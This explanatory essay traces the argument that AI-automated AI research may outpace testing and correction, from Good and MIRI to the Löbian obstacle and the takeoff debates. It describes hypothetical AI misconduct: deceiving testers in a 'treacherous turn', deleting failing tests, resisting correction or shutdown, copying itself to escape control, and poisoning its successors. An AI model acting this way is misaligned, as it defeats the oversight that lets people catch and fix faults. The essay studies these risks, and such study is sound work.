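# Automated AI research and the argument that testing will come too late

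## The argument in brief and the terms it uses

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the work of AI developers: writing code, running experiments, designing training and choosing what to try next. Developers today make a model safe in much the same way they make it useful. They train it, test it for faults and correct what they find, in that version or the next. This works only if they have enough time between versions to find the faults and a test on one system is a fair guide to the system they go on to use. The argument is about whether people will still have time to test and correct new systems if AI systems build them.

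Some of the first people to think about AI safety believed that trial and error would not be enough. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good described a machine that designs better machines. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, later argued that the builders of such a machine would need strong assurance before they switched it on. This worry became less common while trial and error with large models went tolerably well.

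The idea came back in 2026 because leading companies started to describe AI-built AI as something that might soon happen at their own companies. In June, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *When AI builds itself*, which describes engineers handing more and more of the work of building Claude to Claude. OpenAI had voiced a similar concern the previous December, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). In September, Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, urged governments to prepare in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Neither Anthropic nor Chan and colleagues claim that the process is already running by itself.

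### The terms

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. Anthropic uses the phrase only for a system that develops its successor with full autonomy, and adds that this is not inevitable. A laboratory can get close to full autonomy while people still choose the goals, so in practice recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree.

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a large AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less, as if the field had gone from the first version of ChatGPT to the models of 2026 in a single summer. They describe a feedback loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective workforce of researchers, and the larger workforce builds still better systems. They focus on software because a developer can use an improved model for research almost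 immediately, whereas factories take time to produce better chips.

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and defined an intelligence explosion for them somewhat differently, as exponential growth in capability that, past a certain point, sustains itself without human intervention. Recursive self-improvement could happen without an intelligence explosion if AI systems kept building their own successors without people but each improvement got harder to find, so that progress never sped up. The researchers agreed that recursive improvement is possible but disagreed about when it might come. Those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

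Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations its training did not cover. If a user asks for a failing program to pass its tests, an aligned model fixes the program, while a misaligned one might delete the tests.

Testing and iteration means making a system safe by building it, testing it, finding faults and correcting them in the next version. In one round, a developer might catch a model deleting tests, change the training to discourage this, and then check whether the new version still does it. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) makes a modest case for this approach, arguing that developers who cannot solve alignment can still catch misalignment and fix it, much as bumpers along a bowling lane keep a beginner's ball out of the gutter.

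Proof-level assurance is confidence that rests on a formal argument for why a system will behave well, and not only on how it behaved in tests. For example, a programmer can test a new sorting routine by running it on a thousand lists, but to have proof-level assurance, they would need to prove from the code that the output will be in order for every possible list, including those nobody tried.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour time horizon at 50% succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model takes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known series of these measurements. Forecasts of when AI could take over whole research projects often start from that series.

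### The four steps

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Speed: improvement outruns correction. AI systems produce new generations faster than people can find and repair the faults in the last one.
2. Transfer: tests on a weaker system do not settle how a stronger one behaves.
3. Irreversibility: people cannot undo some failures, and so cannot learn from them and try again.
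4. Inheritance: faults pass from an AI system to the successors that it builds.

Therefore people must have assurance in hand before the process starts.

This four-step version of the argument is a reconstruction from writers who stress different parts of it, and some of them would reject the conclusion.

Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to leave less time to steer away from dangers or adapt to them. They add that as people do less of the research, they may lose both the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them, so correction could slow down just as development speeds up. Anthropic reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck in its own work. AI systems may also speed up the checking, and how much they can do so is one of the main open questions.

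MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an essay first published by researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2022, makes the case for transfer most bluntly. AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. Developers cannot train a system by letting it do lethal things and penalising it afterwards. They have to train it where its mistakes are survivable, then rely on its good behaviour carrying over to places where they are not. Some faults may also be absent from weaker systems. Yudkowsky's main example is deliberate deception, since a system has to be fairly capable before it can behave well solely to pass its tests. Researchers could try to provoke such faults early, in the laboratory, but Yudkowsky replies that they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, succeed in producing them, and find remedies that still work on the stronger system.

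Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with an example from spaceflight (ASI is artificial superintelligence). NASA lost its Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had earlier probes to learn from and knew the physics thoroughly, but a vacuum chamber on Earth would not have reproduced those eleven months.

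Critics accept that the last test differs from the real case but dispute how much that matters. In the comments on *Irretrievability*, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects people to learn a lot from experiments before the dangerous point. Another researcher, Sam Marks, suggests that AI systems may start to deceive before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to iterate. One commenter answers that the question was always whether people learn enough, not whether they learn anything. That seems right, so the question is how much of what people learn from tests transfers to the real case, and the example of a space probe cannot answer that for AI.

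The idea of irreversibility comes from the same 2022 essay, where Yudkowsky describes a "first critical try" as the first time people operate a system at a level where misalignment would kill everyone. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) ties the phrase to the moment when an AI system, or a group of them, could disempower humanity if it tried. From then on, safety depends on what the system chooses to do, because limits on its abilities no longer protect anyone. But Carlsmith also shows that irreversibility alone proves little. Sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try too, since the water could be poisoned, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. People also get hard things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by practising in similar enough conditions where the stakes are lower. Irreversibility is alarming when there is some reason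 to expect failure and no good way to rehearse, so much of the argument still depends on transfer.

Inheritance is the step most specific to automated AI research. While people write the training code and select the data, a fault in one model has fewer ways to reach the next. Chan and colleagues warn that once models do that work, a misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors. Anthropic describes a less deliberate version, in which the rare misbehaviour of present models compounds over generations, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. It also says that well-aligned models might instead discover better alignment methods than people have found.

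The process for correcting errors can itself break. Yudkowsky recounts that in 1982 engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to look after its ageing battery. The update overwrote the program that pointed the antenna towards the orbiter, so no later update could reach the lander. AI systems that write the tests and train the next model are part of the repair mechanism, as the antenna was.

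Risk also accumulates over a long chain of successors. Suppose that each generation *n* has an independent chance *p*ₙ of a failure that nobody can undo. The chance of getting through the whole series is the product (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃) and so on. At a constant 1% per generation, the chance of getting through a hundred generations is about 37%. As a commenter on *Irretrievability* points out, the product still falls towards zero even if the risk shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. Independence is a simplification, because successors can inherit faults. A fault in one generation makes a fault in the next more likely, while a sound generation might make the next one safer.

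The argument concludes that people need assurance in advance, but it leaves open what kind. Even Yudkowsky, a pessimist, says in *AGI Ruin* that he is not asking for "provable" alignment, and that he would accept a powerful system with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. Before the moon landing, people had plenty of assurance but no proof that it would succeed. To conclude that proof must come first, one would also have to show that nothing short of a formal argument could be good enough.

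### Two senses of "too late"

The claim that testing will come too late can be a claim about a time limit or a claim about a first try.

In the time-limit sense, developers have too few weeks to test and correct each generation of models. Suppose that a developer needs six weeks to test a model, trace a fault to its cause and retrain. If a new generation arrives every six months, the developer can complete about four rounds of correction before the next one. If a new generation arrives every month, the developer can't finish even one round, and the next model is at work before anyone has understood the last. The number of rounds is the interval between generations divided by the length of a round, so either slower progress or faster testing relieves this worry.

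In the first-try sense, the first dangerous system arrives before anyone has checked a test against such a system. People come to trust a test by comparing its results with what happened afterwards. Nobody can make that comparison for a system able to overpower humanity until one exists, and by then there may be no chance to correct a wrong result. Lengthening the interval between generations to ten years would give the same developer more than eighty rounds of correction, but every one would be on a system that could not have done the damage. Those rounds would surely teach the developer something, but they would not show whether the test gives correct results for a system that could.

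This is why gradual progress does not answer the first-try worry. A comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* distinguishes the time when people can learn from failures from the time when failure kills them, and argues that "continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them." In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares similarly say that people can test beforehand, but the case that matters will not be quite the same.

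A commenter on *Irretrievability* uses the example of an asteroid to distinguish the two senses. If people can send missions to deflect it, they face a time limit. They can launch one mission, see the result and launch another while there is still time. If their only defence is a shield close to the Earth, they face a critical try, because they learn whether the shield works only when the asteroid hits it, even if they finished building it years earlier. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that AI poses both problems at once and that either alone would be a grave challenge.

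The time-limit worry therefore depends on speed and irreversibility, while the first-try worry depends on irreversibility and the failure of transfer, but not on speed. Inheritance makes both worries worse. Evidence that automated AI research will speed up only modestly would ease the time-limit worry but barely change the first-try worry. Evidence that tests on weak systems predict the behaviour of strong ones would do the reverse.

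The argument says "nearly" because speed still matters in one way. Carlsmith thinks the rest of the world, helped by other AI systems, could stay strong enough to keep any single AI system from ever being in a position to take over, and that this is worth working for. A rapid burst of self-improvement makes it harder to achieve. He is less hopeful about preventing a group of AI systems from gaining such a position together. Speed can therefore affect whether a first critical try ever happens, but if one does, slower progress will not have provided the missing test.

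## The early case for proof before launch, 1965 to 2015

### From Good's machine to the seed AI

The argument starts with one paragraph in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it "is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

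Good's passage supplies the argument's claim about speed. It does not mention testing or proof, and its proviso suggests a different plan, in which people build the machine first and the machine then explains how to control it. Under that plan, people would have to rely on the machine's advice before they knew how to control it. Good also moved rather quickly from one better machine to an intelligence explosion, which would not follow if each improvement made the next one much harder to find.

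In 2001 Yudkowsky made the idea more definite with what he called a seed AI, a single program that improves itself by rewriting its own code. At the start, it only needs to program well enough to make itself slightly better, even if it is no smarter than people. The improved version can then find the next change.

Each version of a seed AI writes the next, including the code that decides which changes to accept, so later versions can inherit earlier mistakes. If the programmers make a mistake when they write down the goal, the program will tend to reject a change that corrects it. The program evaluates every proposed change against the goal it already has, and a version with the correct goal would do worse by that standard.

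Yudkowsky set out the danger at greater length in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes. Yudkowsky (2006) opened a draft of it by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. The chapter compares AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. In the reactor that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942, the reaction died away when each fission caused, on average, slightly less than one more. When the physicists pulled the control rods out further, the average rose slightly above one and the reaction grew by itself. If AI has a similar threshold, people can learn little from years of slow progress below it about how fast progress will be above it.

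The chapter also has an early version of the transfer step. Yudkowsky retold a story, which may not be true, about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks for the US Army. The network did well on photographs held back for testing but failed when the army tried it. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. An AI system with a faulty goal could pass its tests in much the same way. If programmers reward a system for making people smile, it may be pleasant and helpful while it is weak, then find a far more drastic way of producing smiles once it is strong. This can happen without any deception, because the system's goal and the programmers' goal happen to lead to the same actions until the system has more options.

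*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) opens by quoting Good's paragraph. In it, Yudkowsky tried to fill the gap Good had left by asking how much more a mind improves when it uses its gains in ability to improve itself again. Growth accelerates if these returns hold up and dies out if they fall quickly. Some of his evidence came from human evolution, where the benefits of larger brains seem to have kept outweighing the drawbacks for a few million years. He called the question an open problem, and it bears only on the speed step of the argument.

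The philosopher Nick Bostrom combined these steps in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and MIRI's researchers relied heavily on it when they drew up their own plans. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) cites Bostrom for the view that an intelligence explosion is especially likely if a system can acquire more hardware, improve its software or design new hardware. It also draws on his work for a reason to doubt tests. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources and without interference, so a capable system with almost any goal has an incentive to mislead the people who might change it. Punishing it for trying to take control would teach it to placate its programmers until it had gained a decisive advantage.

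Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. It is worse than the case of the tank network because the system behaves well in response to being tested, so more tests of the same kind would only produce more good behaviour. The turn is also irreversible, since people can no longer correct the system afterwards. Yudkowsky later expressed this irreversibility as the "first critical try".

### A million rewrites

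The seed AI helps explain why proof seemed so attractive. It might rewrite itself a great many times, and risk accumulates over those rewrites as it does over a chain of successors. If each rewrite has an independent chance *e* of introducing a fault that nobody repairs, the probability that all *n* rewrites succeed is (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

A program with a one-in-a-million chance of failure at each rewrite has only a 37% chance of getting through a million rewrites without a fault. When the chance of at least one failure is small, it is roughly the number of rewrites times the failure rate per rewrite. To have a 99% chance of getting through a million rewrites, the program therefore needs a failure rate of about one in a hundred million.

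It would be very hard to show by testing that a program is this reliable. A program with failure rate *e* has a (1 − *e*)ᴺ chance of passing *N* trials without a failure. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than *e*, a developer needs to run enough trials without a failure to bring that chance below 5%, which takes about 3/*e* trials. For a rate of one in a hundred million, that is about 300 million trials, or nine and a half years at one trial a second. If one trial failed, the developer would need about 470 million in total.

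This also assumes that the trials resemble later rewrites. Trials on the first version of a seed AI sample only the changes that version makes, and the thousandth version will make different ones.

Suppose that every rewrite comes with a valid proof, from the same set of assumptions, that it introduces no fault. The million rewrites then share a single risk, that at least one of the assumptions is false, instead of each carrying a separate one. If the chance of that is 1%, the whole series succeeds with a probability of at least 99%, even for a billion rewrites. Someone who could edit their own brain would face the same choice. Careful thought might justify a handful of changes, but it's hard to see how anyone could justify a billion in a row without something like a proof for most of them.

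However, the result depends heavily on the number of rewrites. A developer who builds ten successors, each with a one in a thousand chance of an unrepaired fault, has a 99% chance of avoiding such faults altogether, so a rate of one in a hundred million is unnecessary. The result also depends on faults going unrepaired. If a separate check catches 99 out of every 100 faulty rewrites in time, a failure rate of one in a million falls to one in a hundred million, and the program's chance of getting through a million rewrites returns to 99% without any proofs. The check must keep working as the program becomes more capable, and it must not miss the same faults as the program does. The calculation therefore supports requiring proof for a program that rewrites itself a million times unattended, but it is much less relevant to a laboratory that trains a new model every few months and inspects it.

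### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program that would require a proof before every change to itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has long worked on machine learning, named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown how a mathematical statement can refer to itself.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which can be any learning program and doesn't have to be a good one. Alongside it runs a second program that searches for proofs. The search begins from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, what its designer knows about the environment, and the value of each outcome. In Schmidhuber's main example, the value that the machine tries to increase is the reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

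*u* = E[ *r*(now) + … + *r*(*T*) ]

Here *r* is the reward at each moment, *T* is the end of the machine's life, and E is the expected value given what the machine has observed. The designer decides what earns a reward. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total each time a certain input arrives, and another might subtract from it when a robot bumps into an obstacle.

The proof searcher generates possible rewrites, each paired with an attempted proof. It stops when it finds a proof that an immediate rewrite leads to higher value than leaving the code as it is. The machine then carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

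Suppose a robot's planning routine takes ten seconds per step, and the searcher finds one that takes only one second. Before installing it, the machine must prove that the robot will collect more reward by switching now than by carrying on, counting the time and energy the switch takes. Carrying on includes continuing the search and perhaps finding a better routine later, so a small gain that would block a larger one fails the test. Schmidhuber could therefore show that any rewrite the machine accepts is the best one available to it, given its resources and initial search method.

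A Gödel machine changes itself only after proving that the change will help, so it would miss some helpful changes even with unlimited computing power. This follows from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. With limited time and memory, the machine also misses changes whose proofs are too long to find, and Schmidhuber notes that for some environments and goals it would never make a change at all. This did not worry him, because he thought people can't do much either when no proof exists. That seems too strong, since programmers improve software every day without proving anything, by trying a change and seeing whether the program runs faster.

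Later systems named after the Gödel machine dropped its requirement for proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, tries out changes to its own code and keeps those that do well in tests. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues found that this approach has a weakness, because a version's score on programming tests is an unreliable guide to how good its descendants will be. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), Amin proposes bringing the proofs back, arguing that language models and better verification tools have made it more realistic to require a proof with each self-modification.

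As a safety measure, the original design has a gap at the beginning. The proofs show that a change is useful according to *u*, but nobody has proved anything about *u* itself. If the designer rewards the wrong thing, the machine will accept exactly the changes that make it better at pursuing it.

### What MIRI asked for in 2014

MIRI's research agenda is the most careful statement of the early case, and it requires less than its reputation suggests. In the first of its two versions, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wrote that where mistakes can put lives at risk, "it is crucial that the theory come first." In the later version, they wrote only that certain theoretical insights must come first.

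They argue against relying on tests mainly because results may not carry over to new conditions and because the stakes are high. They start from an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported in 2002. The pair used an evolutionary program, which tries many designs and keeps the best, to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a repeating signal. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The program could not have found this solution in a simulation that included only the parts that seemed relevant.

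A system cleverer than its programmers could find many more such solutions, in situations they never thought to test. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that because the stakes are so high, even extensive testing is not enough if it is backed only by an intuition that the system will keep working outside the test. They mention the intelligence explosion in a footnote, but their objection to relying on tests does not depend on how fast AI improves.

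They also wanted a "formal understanding" of why the system should behave well, which means knowing precisely what problem the system is supposed to solve and why this particular system should solve it. The second part has to wait until someone has a design for such a system, but they thought researchers could start on the first at once.

They explain this with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, and argued that no mere mechanism could play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculation follows from the last, but in chess no move follows necessarily from the position, and the opponent can reply in different ways. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which was to follow every line of play to the end as a branching tree, then work backwards to find the best move. No computer can build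 the whole tree, so real chess programs take short cuts. But the tree shows what the short cuts approximate, which gives people a reason to expect them to work.

Formal understanding here means a theory that justifies confidence in a method. It falls well short of proof that a given system will always behave, just as nobody proves that a chess program will win its next game. Soares and Fallenstein left program verification out of the agenda because plenty of other people were already working on it.

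They come closest to asking for proof when they discuss self-modification. If a system reaches superintelligence by rewriting itself, they argue, the outcome depends entirely on how well the original system reasoned about its rewrites. This is the inheritance step. They suggest that for dangerous changes a system "may require something akin to formal verification," as engineers use formal methods for autopilot software. This hedged request concerns how an AI system should check its own changes, and most of the system's reasoning could still be ordinary and uncertain. They also doubt that existing methods would be enough. Engineers might verify that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but verifying an AI general that runs a whole war would be a different problem.

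They also did not think people had to solve everything before the first powerful system existed. Early systems could take over the work of designing safer ones "if the research done by those early systems can be sufficiently trusted." People would therefore need enough theory to build a minimal reliable system, which could help with the rest.

This plan depends heavily on which work people hand over. Soares and Fallenstein thought that an automated engineer could contribute to computer vision even if its own vision were poor. But nobody could safely ask a system with an incentive to deceive its programmers to work out how to remove such incentives. They also warned against handing over a task that people don't yet understand. Without probability theory, for example, researchers could only ask a system for good ways to change one's mind, rather than for better approximations to ideal reasoning,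 and they would struggle to tell a good answer from a bad one.

Finally, the agenda assumes that programmers will make mistakes. Much of it is about *corrigibility*, which means designing a system to cooperate when people try to correct it. People can correct an ordinary program by shutting it down and editing the code. A superintelligent one might have copied itself, acquired other hardware or found ways to stop them, so a mistake could be irreversible.

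The agenda's small test case for corrigibility is a shutdown button. The aim is to give a system preferences that make it shut down when someone presses the button, without giving it an incentive to press the button itself or to keep others away from it. Soares and Fallenstein think penalizing manipulation doesn't achieve this, because the system could manipulate people in ways that fall just outside the definition. They reported partial solutions but no satisfactory one. A solution would let developers go on testing and correcting more powerful systems, so the agenda was partly an attempt to keep trial and error possible rather than replace it.

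### Reasoning about a smarter successor

A program that rewrites itself has to evaluate a successor more capable than it is. It can't do this by working out what the successor would do in every situation and checking that each action is acceptable, because if it could predict all of those actions, the successor would not be any smarter. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Marcello Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds greater than their own.

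*Vingean reflection* is reasoning about an agent smarter than oneself without predicting its exact actions. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, did something similar. They could not predict its moves, because then they could have played as well as it did. But as the article *Vingean reflection* explains, they knew how it searched through lines of play, and this gave them good grounds to believe that it was trying to win and was good at it. In *Vingean Reflection*, a report that MIRI released in January 2015, Fallenstein and Soares ask how an AI system could reason reliably about far more intelligent versions of itself.

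MIRI's researchers said that an agent "tiles" if it can approve a successor that works by the same principles, which can approve another, and so on without end. They studied agents that rely on logical proof because logic was the clearest setting in which to ask for very high confidence, but they soon ran into a serious problem there.

### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose an agent reasons in a formal theory T, a set of axioms and rules that covers at least ordinary arithmetic, and takes an action only when it has found a proof in T that the action is safe. The agent is considering building a successor that runs faster and finds longer proofs, but also uses T and requires a proof of safety before it acts. To approve the successor, the agent would have to reason roughly as follows.

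1. I can't work out in advance which actions my successor will take.
2. But I know that it will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
3. If T proves that an action is safe, the action is safe.
4. So whatever my successor does will be safe.

The third line causes the trouble. Although the agent relies on T for everything it does, it acts only on what it can prove in T. It must therefore prove the third line in T as well, for every action the successor might take.

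The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that this is impossible for any theory worth using. By his theorem, T can prove "if T proves S, then S" only for statements S that T already proves. The agent has not yet proved that its successor's future actions are safe, because it doesn't know what they are. If T could prove "if T proves S, then S" for every S, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

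The proof of Löb's theorem is short. Write □S for "T proves S", and assume that T proves □S → S.

- Gödel's method of self-reference gives a sentence L which, as T can prove, is equivalent to □L → S. In words, L amounts to "if T proves L, then S".
- Suppose for a moment that T proves L. Then T proves □L → S, which is the same thing. T also proves □L, because T can verify any particular proof. Putting these together, T proves S.
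- T is strong enough to carry out the reasoning in the last step itself, so T proves □L → □S.
- By the assumption, T proves □S → S. So T proves □L → S.
- But □L → S is equivalent to L, so T proves L. It follows that T proves □L, and therefore that T proves S.

In the special case where S is 0 = 1, the theorem implies that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

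Giving the first agent a stronger theory solves the problem for only a limited number of generations. Let T₁ be T plus the axiom "if T proves S, then S" for every statement S. An agent that reasons in T₁ can go through all four lines for a successor that reasons in T, and approve it. But it can't approve a successor that reasons in T₁, because Löb's theorem applies to T₁ too. Approving that successor takes a still stronger theory T₂, and so on. If the first agent starts with T₅, it can build a successor with T₄, which can build one with T₃. After five generations the line reaches an agent with only T, which can't approve any successor of the same kind. Each generation has to reason in a weaker theory than its parent, but self-improvement is meant to produce successors that reason at least as well.

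The same difficulty can affect a Gödel machine. If a rewrite speeds up one routine, the machine may be able to prove directly that the rewrite is useful. But if the rewrite's value depends on other rewrites that the new code will later accept, the machine has to rely on proofs that nobody has found yet, which is again the problem at the third line.

### Ways around the obstacle

Researchers found several partial solutions. One is to weaken what the agent has to prove. It proves only that its successor will never act without a proof in T that the action is safe, and will never build an agent that lacks this restriction. It does not have to prove that all of the successor's actions will be safe. The agent can check the restriction by inspecting the successor's code, without having to show that T can be trusted. The people who built the first agent trust T for their own reasons, so they can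 conclude for themselves that the successor's actions will be safe. The drawback is that the restriction permanently fixes the logic used to check actions, so no generation can improve it. That might be acceptable for a single capable system with a limited purpose, but it severely limits a system that is supposed to improve without end.

Other results place conditions on the environment. Fallenstein and Soares showed in 2014 that certain proof-based agents can approve successors like themselves if they can prove that their environment has some convenient properties. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) showed that one suitable kind of environment is a causal graph (a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects) that has a particular structure. These results establish that the obstacle isn't absolute, but the agents are toy models in tidy environments, which are very different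 from a world that a system knows only in part.

A third approach is to let agents assign probabilities to logical statements instead of requiring certainty. This is more realistic, since any practical system must act on conclusions it has not proved. But Soares and Fallenstein reported that many of the obstacles also arise in early versions of probabilistic logic.

Attempts to let agents trust their successors can also make them trust too much. Suppose an agent's goal is for someone to press a button eventually. If it can prove that its successor will make sure this happens, it has no reason to press the button today. The successor can reason the same way about its own successor, so every agent in the chain can justify leaving the job to the next, and nobody ever presses the button. A good theory of self-trust has to let an agent approve its successors without letting it justify endless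 delay.

People might still need to work on this obstacle even if a system clever enough to rewrite itself might also be clever enough to solve it, because the two abilities need not arrive together. A system could become good at finding changes that make it more capable well before it becomes good at judging whether those changes preserve its goals, just as a programmer can speed up a program long before they can prove it correct. In the meantime, the system could improve itself while taking risks that its builders would never have accepted.

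It is less clear how much the logical obstacle matters for practical systems. It follows from a rule that an agent acts only on what it can prove in one fixed theory, and nobody has to adopt that rule. People don't follow it, yet they hand work over to colleagues who are cleverer than they are. Soares and Fallenstein accepted that real systems would have to use uncertain reasoning, and defended the formal work as a good starting point. That defence is reasonable, and it makes the Löbian obstacle a warning about one way to get extreme reliability, rather than evidence that every self-improving system must fail. The obstacle does show how far researchers were from being able to meet the demand for proof. In 2015 they had no general method by which even an idealised agent could prove that it was safe to build a better version of itself.

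### What a proof would leave open

If someone found such a method, an agent could prove that its successors would pursue the same goal as reliably as it did. But the proof would still start from axioms about the world. A proof about Bird and Layzell's circuit could have described every component and been free of errors, yet still have given the wrong prediction because it left out the radio signals in the room.

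The larger gap is that a system's stated goal may differ from what its operators want. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a system that sets out to cure cancer by stealing resources, covering the biosphere with robotic laboratories and kidnapping people for experiments. Its operators meant "cure cancer without doing anything bad", but that phrase depends on a great deal of shared human knowledge that nobody has written down. The system is already pursuing its stated goal, so proving that it does so would not help.

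Even a system that understood its operators' intentions perfectly well might have no motive to follow them, unless someone had built it to do so. Similarly, people understand that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway.

Solving the Löbian obstacle could make a mistake in a system's goal worse, because the better a system is at ensuring that its successors keep its goal, the more faithfully it passes on a faulty one. Preserving a goal through many rewrites is valuable if the goal is right, but if it is wrong, people need the system to accept a change. This is one reason Soares and Fallenstein treated correction as a separate problem.

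They thought it implausible, and perhaps impossible, for anyone to write out human intentions in full. A system would have to learn them from examples, which can mislead. If the training data label scenes with happy people as good and scenes with suffering people as bad, the simplest lesson may be that people value human-shaped objects that look happy, and the system might fill the world with smiling dolls. The agenda suggests that a system should notice where its examples leave the answer open and ask its operators about those cases. People would still have to judge whether it had learned the right thing from a limited set of examples. The proof would therefore depend on premises about whether that learning transfers to new cases, and much of the evidence about those premises would have to come from tests.

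## How testing and iteration became the accepted approach, 2008 to 2023

The case for developing theory before launch assumed that one program would rewrite itself until nobody could control it. Between 2008 and 2019, several critics argued that AI would develop differently. Meanwhile, researchers found ways of building AI that suited testing much better than proof. By 2023, leading companies had made testing and iteration their official policy, although they still took many of the early worries seriously.

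### Hanson and the many inventors

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts about whether an AI system could improve itself very quickly, a process they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects these posts and a transcript of their in-person debate in 2011.

Hanson expected AI to change the world much as farming and industry had, with many people improving many technologies over decades or centuries. A later essay, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, illustrates his view with gears. Gears helped people build steam engines, which led to railways, and no single inventor kept all the benefits. Similarly, a company with a better learning method might gain a lead, but its rivals could copy the method or build on it.

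Yudkowsky thought AI was different from inventions like the steam engine because an improved AI system could itself invent the next system. If most of the gains stayed inside one program, that program could get far ahead before anyone else had time to copy it.

Hanson's view weakens the argument's step about speed, because developers would have years to find and correct faults. It also weakens the step about irreversibility, since it would be harder for a system with many near-equals to overpower everyone. It does less to answer the worry about transfer, because a hundred companies using similar training methods and tests could all miss the same fault.

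### Christiano's slow takeoff

Researchers use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days.

In a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, Christiano proposed a definition of slow takeoff that people could check against economic statistics. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, he called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles over a one-year period. A slow takeoff would similarly include an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling.

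An economy that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. It has to grow by about 19% a year to double in four years, and by 100% to double in one. Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore still be very fast by ordinary standards, and could count as moderate on Bostrom's scale.

Christiano argued that people would build very powerful AI before they built incredibly powerful AI. The earlier systems might raise economic growth to 50% a year, but not to 100%. He thought the gap would probably last years. That would give developers more time, and they could also study each year's systems to learn about the somewhat stronger ones that came next.

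However, world output is an awkward measure of this. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually yet have little effect on the whole economy until it was close to transforming it. Suppose AI accounts for 0.5% of world output, and AI output grows tenfold every year while the rest of the economy stays the same size. If total output starts at 100, it reaches about 105 after one year, 150 after two and 600 after three. Output quadruples in the third year without having doubled over any earlier four-year period, so Christiano's definition would count this as a fast takeoff, even though AI output grew at the same rate throughout.

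Yudkowsky had a different objection. He expected economic growth to stay at around 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. Someone worried about irreversibility needs to know when AI systems could first take control, which could happen before they add much to world output.

### Drexler's automated research without a seed AI

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) accepted that AI progress might become extremely fast, but he didn't expect a self-rewriting agent to drive it. If AI can gradually automate all human tasks, it can gradually automate those that make up AI research. One system might search for better network designs while another writes tests and a third designs chips. Together they could produce better AI systems without any of them changing its own code.

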